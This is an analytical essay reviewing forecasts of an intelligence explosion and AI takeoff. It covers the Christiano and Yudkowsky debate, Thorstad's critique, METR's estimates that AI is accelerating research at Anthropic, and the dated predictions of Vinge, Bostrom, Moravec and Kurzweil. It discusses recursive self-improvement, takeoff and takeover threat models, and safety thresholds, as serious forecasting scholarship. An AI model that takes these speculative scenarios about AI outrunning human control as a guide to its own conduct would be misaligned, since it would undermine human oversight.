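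Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be making money from it. Yudkowsky replied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology may have almost none of the effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have most of what a human brain has but can't get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. He expected the economy to grow at its usual rate until the world suddenly ended, partly because of regulation. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it, so a smarter designer would barely speed up the process.

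Christiano answered the argument about chimpanzees by saying that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could jump. He expected AI companies to improve usefulness steadily because they do select for it. Yudkowsky thought that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change in design had made many new kinds of problem solvable at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar change. His argument shows that such a jump is possible, but Christiano's gives a reason to think that developers will achieve most of the gain in smaller steps, beginning with systems much weaker than people. Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that generality would first appear in a weak system, but denied that several years of moderate change would have to follow.

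They also read AlphaGo differently. Christiano thought that computer Go had improved quickly because a large laboratory took over the problem from individual programmers, and that such a jump is much less likely once rich companies are already competing. A result can also look sudden when progress has been fairly steady. When AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad by solving five of the six problems, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve.

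In hindsight, the most important disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky was about AI that does AI research. Christiano expected AI to speed up research gradually. At some point it would double the speed of the whole field, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. These shrinking intervals are almost the same as those in Yudkowsky's teenage essay, so the "slow" takeoff could end just as abruptly as the fast one. They differed about what people would see first. When Christiano talked about AI doing all of the research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that happens "after the end of the world". He pictured a "weird powerful prototype" whose predecessors had not been useful enough to automate much research.

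Christiano also expected trillions of dollars of investment in AI, and probably trillions in revenue, before the end. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The next day he was less firm, and could imagine the first path to dangerous AI emerging during a commercial gold rush, though he thought everybody would still die.

Yudkowsky was reluctant to bet on nearer events. He felt he had no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and spread to many programmers. Christiano objected that someone who wants credit when the future surprises other people has to say in advance what they expect. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion implies little about programming assistants, so Yudkowsky had some excuse. But the objection is right about AlphaGo and GPT-3, which he counted in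 his favour though he had not predicted them either. Ben Garfinkel, a later critic, considered him overconfident about takeoff.

By this time he had dropped his forecast dates and the plan for a carefully designed seed AI. He mostly expected general AI to arrive long before anyone tried to build something as complicated as a chimpanzee. He still thought the decisive system was more likely to come from one project outside the main industry, but his conclusion no longer depended on this. He still believed that there was a threshold beyond which an AI's improvements make still larger ones possible, and that the last stage would be too fast for people to react.

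### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) is willing to grant that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. The singularity, as he defines it, also requires machines to quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent. With ordinary exponential growth, an AI whose intelligence doubles every two years needs twenty years to improve a thousandfold, so defenders of the hypothesis usually assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

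To get this curve, Bostrom assumed that a system becomes easier to improve as it gets smarter. He based this on the idea that computers had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. The research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Other fields show the same pattern. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. People find the easy ideas first, and Thorstad sees no reason to expect AI research to be different.

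He adds that a process can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Energy and the size of atoms also limit chips. Exponential increases in computing power have so far produced roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

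Thorstad is right about Bostrom's use of Moore's law. But the figure of eighteen can also support a reply to him. Over those 43 years, the capacity of chips doubled about 21 times, while the research needed to keep up the pace doubled only about four times:

doublings of capacity ÷ doublings of research effort = 21 / 4 ≈ 5

If programs running on the chips had done the research, and their number had grown in line with the capacity of the chips, research effort would have doubled 21 times. Four doublings were enough to keep the pace constant, so the pace would have risen sharply. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, as long as the ratio is above 1. The reply also weakens the point about linear gains, because twice the hardware can run twice as many copies of a program, even if it may not make the program twice as clever. Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution,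 published nine years before Thorstad's paper, supports the same conclusion, since brains did not become steeply harder to improve during the evolution that led to humans.

This reply rests on the assumption that research needs only thinking. Chip research also needs factories, and AI research needs large experiments, so the bottleneck is the part of Thorstad's case that holds up best. A tenfold limit on how much research speeds up would rule out a takeoff in hours like the one Yudkowsky forecast in 2001. Researchers could still do ten years of work in one, which is plenty for a takeoff that lasts a few years.

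### How much AI now speeds up AI research

For a long time nobody could observe the feedback loop these arguments were about. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks looking for it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026), METR's researchers studied results for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

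The size of the speed-up is quite uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's internal models are added. Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping competitors.

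There is also a dispute about the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company will buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this deserves part of the credit. Tadepalli uses a simple model:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If labour and computing power both double, the pace of progress doubles. If only labour doubles, the pace rises by a factor of about 1.46, and doubling it with labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. By this accounting, AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from the amount of code Anthropic's staff added per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Eight times the code doesn't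 mean eight times the research, but if the code is as good as before, in all of Kwa's models AI has more than doubled each researcher's output, though some colleagues disagree.

Even on Tadepalli's figures, AI is now speeding up the work that improves AI. This supports a premise that Good and the early singularitarians had to take on trust. But the speed-up looks much more like the one Christiano described in 2021 than the one Yudkowsky described. It arrived while people were still doing much of the research, in a company with many customers. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd 2026) puts revenue growth at the leading AI companies at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Yudkowsky thought a mediocre stage of self-improvement might last a month or an hour, and it has already lasted longer. World output has not doubled in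 four years, so Christiano's test is still unresolved.

The need for vast computing power also counts against Yudkowsky's 2001 view that a cluster of ordinary computers would be enough for AI. The systems that now help with AI research come from a few companies that spend enormous sums on hardware, and no small team with a deep insight built one first. This doesn't show that a mind must always need so much computing power, because, as Yudkowsky argued when discussing dates, the requirement falls as people learn more. An AI built at great expense might find a much cheaper design.

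The large companies' record does not fully support Hanson either. He expected leaks and shared standards to keep competitors close together. So far no company has left all the others far behind, but Anthropic's redactions show that some knowledge it considers valuable has not leaked.

Whether the acceleration will turn into an explosion is harder to say. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra's 2020 report had given 2052 as the middle date. The old shrinking series shows how much depends on the "if". Suppose that progress which used to take a year now takes six months, and that each further step of the same size takes a fixed fraction f of the time of the one before. Then

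time until the series runs away = 6 months / (1 − f)

This is one year if f is one half and five years if f is 0.9. If f is 1, there is no runaway, and AI keeps improving at twice the old pace. We can use METR's estimate of the current pace to work out roughly how long the first step takes, but we can infer very little about f from it. Thorstad made a similar complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued for an intelligence explosion from a single episode in the early history of computing.

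METR looked for things that might stop the acceleration over the next year and found no obvious bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. That makes an f below 1 more believable in the short run, but it is only weak evidence against Thorstad, who accepts that returns can stay level or even rise for a while before they fall.

METR's tests of public models also show rapid progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, which will make it harder to tell steady acceleration from a sudden jump. Much of the evidence about Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it may not carry over to more complex work.

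Anthropic's safety threshold for this kind of acceleration applies if AI doubles the pace of overall progress compared with the period before AI contributed much, or if the company expects it to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had probably crossed it already.

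All of this evidence comes from a period in which people still choose the research problems, check the results and pay for the computers. Yudkowsky's forecast is mainly about what happens when an AI no longer needs people. In 2021 he said he would expect "weird, discontinuous, and fatal" behaviour even if the path to general AI ran through an ordinary competitive industry. A few years of gradual acceleration would therefore not refute his forecast, though they do make it harder to believe that the first warning will come only a few hours before superintelligence.

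## Vinge and Bostrom: forecasts given as ranges

In 2001, Yudkowsky gave a range of 2005 to 2020, which has now passed. Vernor Vinge had given a range of 2005 to 2030 in 1993, and he was still defending 2030 in 2018. In 1997, Nick Bostrom made a case that superintelligence would arrive by about 2033. Neither Vinge nor Bostrom withdrew his text, and as of December 2026 both periods have several years left.

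### Vinge's reasons for 2005 to 2030

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge wrote in the abstract that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Later in the paper, he mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years, so he gave calendar years as well: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

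He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he saw four ways in which it could lead to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- connections between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human brain

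Vinge thought that having several routes was a reason for confidence. If four independent routes each had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. Vinge's four routes, however, share a dependence on hardware. He wrote that the first three depended on better hardware, and later added that biology did too, indirectly. If there is only an 80 percent chance that hardware keeps improving, the 76 percent falls to about 61 percent, and no number of extra routes can raise it above 80.

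Vinge thought the human-computer route, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than pure AI, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

Estimates of the brain's computing power varied enormously. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's forecast covered almost the same period. This is a little odd, because he expected many false starts with the software, and thought that machines would think only once computers were substantially more powerful than brains. If computers had matched the brain only in the late 2020s, his upper limit would have left hardly any time for the false starts or for computers to become more powerful.

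A minority at the workshop suspected that computers might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the human brain. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or fifty years at eighteen months each. If the gap was that large, Vinge thought, the singularity might never come, because people would be unable to automate the design of better chips and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s.

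### A takeoff in hours or in decades

Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution and to surprise perhaps even the researchers who triggered it. In notes from 2003 in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), he distinguished a hard takeoff of a few hundred hours from a soft one lasting decades or even more than a century. Two years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge 2005), he shortened the hard takeoff to perhaps under a hundred hours and gave it some "plausibility -- even likelihood". He found it hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, because nobody could plan for it.

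In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said most of his friends thought a hard takeoff was extremely unlikely. He gave two reasons for taking it seriously. The first was the Slammer computer worm, which he recalled had reached nearly every vulnerable computer in the world in about twenty minutes. The second was that early humans had changed their surroundings far faster than other animals could adapt.

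The worm shows how quickly a finished program can spread, but it did not become more intelligent as it spread, so the comparison with early humans is more relevant. In 1993 Vinge wrote that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A similar gap between people and their successors would compress a century of progress into about five weeks, if thinking is what limits progress. As the debate over takeoff showed, factories and experiments may limit it instead.

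### Keeping the range for twenty-five years

Vinge kept the range. More recalls in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that in 1997 Vinge said his estimates had not changed, though he gave the lower limit as 2004. In the 2003 notes he still called the range "reasonable". Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that the singularity was on schedule. Danaylov (2012), in *The Singularity and Schools*, quotes him as "still where I was in my 1993 essay". In April 2018 he said in Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018) that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence, assuming it was possible, had not happened by 2030. He died on 20 March 2024, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

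Journalists sometimes made Vinge's forecast sound narrower or firmer than it was. The introduction to IT World Canada's *AI will surpass human intelligence after 2020* (2007) said he expected the singularity any time after 2020, but in the interview he spoke only of "the next few decades". In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), the science writer John Horgan reported that the singularity would happen "no later than 2030, according to Vinge", although Vinge had said only that a later date would surprise him.

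Vinge later qualified his forecast. When McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, asked whether it was on track, Vinge said yes but added the condition that no catastrophe such as nuclear war intervened. His "if possible" in 2018 was less of a change, since he had already written in 1993 that the singularity might not happen.

Vinge's view of the routes to superintelligence changed more than his dates. He told McCauley that pure AI had been "in eclipse" and that small networked computers built into everyday objects were doing very well. By 2010 he listed these as a separate route, "Digital Gaia", and no longer listed biology. AI has since moved far ahead of the other routes. Because he had not tied his dates to any one route, he could keep them whichever route was ahead. That makes the forecast sturdier, but a disappointment in one field gave him little reason to reconsider.

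Should the years without a singularity have made him less confident? Suppose that "surprised" meant a 10 percent chance of an arrival after 2030 or never, and that he spread the other 90 percent evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. By early 2018 half of those years had passed and 45 of the 90 points were left:

chance of arrival by the end of 2030 = 45 / (45 + 10) ≈ 82 percent

So he could still reasonably say in 2018 that he would be surprised. In December 2026, with four years left, the same calculation gives about 58 percent. It accounts only for elapsed time, and AI's progress since 2018 is a reason to go higher.

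### The "Age of Failed Dreams"

In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk at the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge 2007), about how he might turn out to be wrong. He began by saying that he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he thought a good science-fiction writer or planner should always consider alternatives.

The likeliest cause of failure, in his view, was that nobody would work out how to write the software. He had already called this the strongest argument against the singularity in his 2003 notes, where he proposed a half-joking law:

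greatest possible effectiveness of software = constant × log(effectiveness of hardware)

Under this law, making hardware a thousand times better improves software by only about ten equal steps, one for each doubling. Thorstad's later examples of linear gains from exponentially improving hardware fit this pattern.

In the talk, Vinge described what people would see if this happened. Large software projects would fail so badly that their owners had to abandon them. Customers would stop asking for faster chips because they had no use for them, and manufacturers would slow down, so Moore's law would end even without a physical barrier. Entertainment would be superb, and there would be huge databases that nobody could properly exploit. By 2040, "nerds in old-folks homes" would wander around asking where the singularity was.

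He then imagined three longer futures. One was a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, possibly ending in war. Another was a golden age with a smaller population and a high standard of living everywhere. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapsed and recovered, which he thought much more plausible than the golden age. He wanted people to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth to survive such disasters.

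The talk helps in judging Vinge's forecast because he described the signs of failure in advance. Nearly the opposite has happened. AI companies want far more computing power than they had in 2007, and they use it to run software that nobody could have written by hand. This doesn't show that the singularity will arrive by 2030, but the failure Vinge considered most likely has not occurred so far.

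### Bostrom's hardware estimate

Bostrom's 1997 paper, published the following year, is more explicit about its inputs. Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying four numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ and treated it as roughly an upper limit, because the brain seems to use many neurons to do the same job. For the lower limit he took Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, which is based on the retina.

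The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, so speeds had to double about six times to reach the lower figure. Bostrom expected this in 2004 if speeds doubled every twelve months and in 2008 if they doubled every eighteen. His dates for the upper figure, 2015 and 2024, fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which is about seventeen doublings from the 1997 speed.

He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to such machines. Adding ten years to 2024 gives 2034, very close to the end of the first third of the century. But he also wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, so both of his dates for the upper figure depended on a trend he did not trust that far ahead.

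Bostrom's "wild guess" for software was that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. He argued that they might not need to learn much, because the cortex seems to be a general-purpose learner. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. He thought the brain might use only two or three learning rules.

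Bostrom was right that a fairly simple learning method could achieve a lot with plenty of computing power, but he dismissed backpropagation, the method that succeeded. Backpropagation adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". Developers now use it to train language models with many billions of connections.

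Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI. Even if nobody improved the software, computer upgrades that doubled the AI's speed every eighteen months would make it eight times as fast after four and a half years. He meant this as a minimum, since AIs would also help to design better AIs and could copy skills from one another without repeating the training. In his 2009 essay, he still expected a very fast transition.

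### The four postscripts

Bostrom added the first postscript in October 1998, reporting that a new IBM machine that performed 10¹³ operations a second was on or slightly ahead of the trend. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected and that the planned Blue Gene computer would exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second around 2005. He also suggested measuring progress by how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys, since designers were increasingly linking many processors together.

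By October 2005 the supercomputer speed record was 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a quarter of what Bostrom had expected from Blue Gene but well above Moravec's estimate for the brain. The record had doubled about every thirteen months since December 1997, close to the faster of the paper's two rates. But Bostrom saw "no dramatic breakthrough" in general AI.

In 1997 Bostrom had blamed AI's failures in the 1970s and 1980s on computers with the processing power of an insect. But if 10¹⁴ was the right figure for a brain, a lack of computing power no longer explained why human-level AI was missing, although few AI researchers could use the fastest machine. The same postscript includes a much higher figure, 2 × 10¹⁹, from a project to simulate brain tissue in great detail. Bostrom did not calculate a date from it, but his method would have given about 2022 to 2030, compared with 2015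 to 2024 in the original paper.

In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom said that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also make a case against the claim. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50 percent.

Bostrom's 2008 reading of his 1997 paper is a fair reinterpretation rather than a disguised retraction, because in 1997 he had promised to outline a case and called his guess about software wild. But he gave no overall probability then, so nobody can tell whether the 2008 figure was a change of mind or what he had thought all along.

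Bostrom was later less specific about timing. In his 2014 book, as quoted by AI Impacts, he gave human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He based this on surveys of experts rather than his own count of synapses. In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, he compared humanity to children playing with a bomb and wrote that "we have little idea when the detonation will occur". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) says he "rarely makes concrete predictions". The book's range ends later than 2033 even though human-level AI is an easier milestone than superintelligence, so his forecast seems to have moved modestly later.

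### What annotation lets a reader check

Because Bostrom kept the paper available, readers can redo his arithmetic and see which parts failed. The lower hardware estimate came true within his dates, but his guess about neuroscience did not. Readers can also find a miss he never mentioned by comparing his hopes for Blue Gene in 2000 with the record he reported in 2005. They can't make these checks from the blanket notices on Yudkowsky's early writings.

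Annotation also has weaknesses. Bostrom notes on his page that he revised the paper in October 1998, when he added the first postscript, but he doesn't mark his changes to the main text. The postscripts come after the conclusion, so someone who reads only the abstract will find the case for 2033 and miss the probability of less than 50 percent. A notice at the top would prevent that mistake. The last postscript is eighteen years old, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks today.

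Vinge's web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists the 1993 essay beside his later talks without a warning, as one would expect if he still agreed with it. The 2003 notes are more informative than the essay alone because they add the argument about software that he thought he had missed.

### What would count as a miss

Some people have already judged Vinge's forecast by the thirty years in the abstract. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in an online list of AI predictions, marks it as incorrect because 2023 passed without superhuman intelligence. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* says that his visions have arguably come true "almost to the exact year". The range in calendar years is the better test, because Vinge offered it to remove the ambiguity and kept repeating it. Its lower limit has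 held, but this deserves only a little credit because few people expected a singularity before 2005.

Vinge's forecast will have failed if 2030 ends without superhuman intelligence and without a catastrophe that prevented it. "Superhuman" needs a strict reading, because in 1993 he already thought that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. On a lenient reading, the human-computer route had succeeded before he made the forecast. In 2010 he described beings that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", a standard today's AI systems don't meet. After a soft takeoff, people could still disagree in 2031 about whether the Singularity had begun. His 2018 qualifier, "if possible", shouldn't excuse a miss, because then he could be wrong only if superhuman intelligence arrived late, not if it never arrived.

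Bostrom set a stricter standard by explicitly excluding companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. If nobody has built a superintelligence by the end of 2033, his 1997 argument will have pointed to the wrong period, but his 2008 probability will look reasonable. If somebody builds one in 2032, his score will depend on a number he did not give, since "less than 50 percent" could mean 45 or 5. On the scale Christiano proposed for the Olympiad bet, the scores for those two would differ by more than three bits.

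## Moravec, Kurzweil and Goertzel: dates kept and dates moved

Vinge and Bostrom gave ranges, but Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel named particular years, and none of them has disowned his early work. Moravec moved his forecast of human-level machines by about fifty years between 1978 and 1988 and has barely changed it since. Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999. Goertzel said in 2006 that the singularity was ten years away if people really tried, and in 2024 that superintelligence could arrive by 2029.

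### Moravec's first estimate

As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec programmed a robot cart to steer around obstacles with a television camera. The computer took several minutes to process each picture, and he concluded that it was far too slow for the job. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs or, as McCarthy joked, two Newtons and three Einsteins.

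In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978), he estimated in two ways how much faster computers had to become. He reckoned that human vision applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to a million-point image every second. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one of them:

10,000 operations a second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million

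So the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow. For the second estimate, Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits a second. He called this about a million times the PDP-10's power, though his own figures give nearly five million.

At the time, $1,000 bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five, so that in about ten years $1 million would buy as much power as a brain. He was not very worried about software, because "with enough power anything will fly". On a fast enough machine, researchers could try clumsy programs and use the best of them to write better ones.

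According to Moravec's 2004 account, his 1974 forecast required an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme and a few billion dollars, and by the end of the 1970s he was allowing twenty years. The failed forecast in his 1978 text was bolder than either version he remembered.

### The estimate of 1988

Ten years later, Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) gave a more careful version. He started with the retina, the best-understood large circuit in the human nervous system, and compared it with computer vision programs that detect edges and motion. He then scaled up to the whole brain by counting neurons:

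10⁹ operations a second for the retina × 10,000 = 10¹³ operations a second for the brain

He also needed a price trend. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of his first interview in many years, he spent months in libraries working out how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous century, starting with clerks who used pen and paper. If the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030.

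Moravec's estimate of the brain's power had hardly changed since 1978, but he had two other good reasons to move the date. Part of the shift came from a slower price trend. In 1978 he had expected computing power per dollar to grow a thousandfold in ten years, but by 1991 he put the long-run rate at a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, his 1978 figures imply that a computer as powerful as the brain would cost a million dollars in 1998 and a thousand dollars in 2018. He also no longer expected anyone to pay for a giant AI computer, so he now forecast when an ordinary laboratory could afford one.

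### 2010 or 2028

In his 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky interpreted Moravec as predicting human-level AI around 2010. Scott Alexander used the same year in 2022, according to *Hans Moravec*, an index to posts on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Several readers objected, and one cited the words "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68 of *Mind Children*, which would mean 2028. Another reader looked through the book and thought this passage was about cheap hardware, not intelligent machines.

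Moravec expected a supercomputer to have enough power to imitate a person by 2010, but he didn't expect anyone to use one that way, so 2010 is the wrong date for his forecast of human-level AI. He gave his reasons in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). Supercomputers were rare and expensive, scientists needed them for other calculations, and there were already plenty of people. He thought AI research would have to wait for cheaper computers.

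The objectors' 2028 is much closer, though it fits the hardware better than the robots. The book opens with a forecast that Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." That means by 2038. Moravec's figures from three years later give the same answer. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991), he wrote that robots then ran on computers capable of about 10⁶ operations a second, so they needed to become 10⁷ times faster. At a thousandfold every twenty years,

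years to wait = 20 × log₁₀(10⁷) / 3 ≈ 47

This again gives 2038. He therefore forecast affordable brain-scale hardware for about 2028 to 2030 and human-level robots for the following decade.

The correction matters because Yudkowsky used Moravec as an early example of a biological estimate that had failed. The date Moravec forecast in 1988 has not arrived, so that forecast can't yet count as a failure. Moravec's 1978 essay would have been a better example, since there he did expect the hardware and the intelligence to arrive at nearly the same time.

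The part of Moravec's 1988 forecast whose date has passed was met several years early and well below the price he predicted. By 2004, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec's company, Seegrid, was then building vehicles with about a ten-thousandth of that computing power, which he compared to a guppy's brain.

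### The order in which abilities arrived

Moravec's later dates are close together:

| Written | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 1978 | The power of a brain for $1 million in about ten years |
| 1988 | Robots with human intelligence common by 2038 |
| 1991 | Robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040 |
| 1995 | No job that people do better than robots by around 2040 |
| 1999 | Human-level machines by 2040, and machines that surpass people by 2050 |

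The 1995 date comes from a *Wired* interview in Elon University's collection of predictions, and the last pair from Moravec's *Robot* (1999). For that book he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁴ operations a second, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by neuron count. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, according to his preview of the book's third chapter (Moravec 1998). At the old rate of improvement, a tenfold increase in the estimate would have delayed the hardware by almost seven years. But the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected in the 1990s, which roughly offset the delay. He still expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power by about 2030.

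In 1991 Moravec also predicted that robots would develop over four generations of about a decade each. The first, from 2000 to 2010, would have the brainpower of a reptile and do chores such as cleaning bathrooms and cooking from fresh ingredients. The second would learn from reward and punishment, like a small mammal. The third would rehearse tasks in a simulated world and might be as clever as a monkey. For the fourth, in the 2030s, engineers would combine such a robot with a reasoning program to produce something with most human abilities. He thought perception and movement were the hard part, since they had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent and people weren't very good at it.

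Development has not followed this order. Language models converse, write software and prove theorems without having had a body, while household robots are far behind Moravec's schedule. He told his interviewer in 2026 that his current robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. He was right that reasoning would be easier for machines than housework, but he expected a working robot to come first and supply the reasoning program with its knowledge of the world. Developers instead got that knowledge largely from text.

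Moravec had also dismissed neural networks, the technique that worked, listing them in 1991 among the "well publicized fads" of the previous decade. Geoffrey Hinton was developing them down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Moravec compared such attempts to a cargo cult, which copies the look of an airfield and hopes that planes will come. He had imagined that engineers would write an advanced AI's motives into it in detail. Since nobody writes a neural network that way, he now doubts that people can control one, and he expects that people will have to make way for it regardless.

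Even so, Huxiu reports that Moravec, now 77 and retired, has not taken back his ideas and considers AI roughly on track. That is fair with regard to computing power, where his view has held up much better than McCarthy's view that a 1960s computer would be enough. But a forecaster who gets the date right and the route wrong has been partly lucky, and Moravec says much the same about himself.

### Kurzweil's two dates

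Kurzweil drew heavily on Moravec's graphs but attached firmer dates to them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be mistaken for a person in conversation. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept 2029 and added 2045 for the singularity, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeated both. In a 2024 interview with The New York Times, summarized in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI*, he pointed to a graph of computing power and again gave 2045.

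*Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about Kurzweil, quotes his predictions that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold.

He derives the dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He has claimed that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when it began. One can get this figure by doubling the rate every decade and counting each decade at its final rate:

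10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because the numbers on his exponential curve are so large by then, but the curve is smooth at that point. A commenter under *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 reply to Kurzweil by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, pointed out that an exponential curve never reaches infinity in a finite time, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

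Kurzweil can keep his dates fixed because he reads those for human-equivalent AI and the singularity off the same long trend. He traces that trend back to the first cells, so a disappointing decade in AI or a sudden breakthrough hardly changes it. In Yudkowsky's old calculation, by contrast, the singularity came four years after human-equivalent AI, so a three-year delay in human-equivalent AI would have delayed the singularity by three years too. Yudkowsky commented under Aaronson's post that Kurzweil gives self-improving AI no role "except maintaining the current curve".

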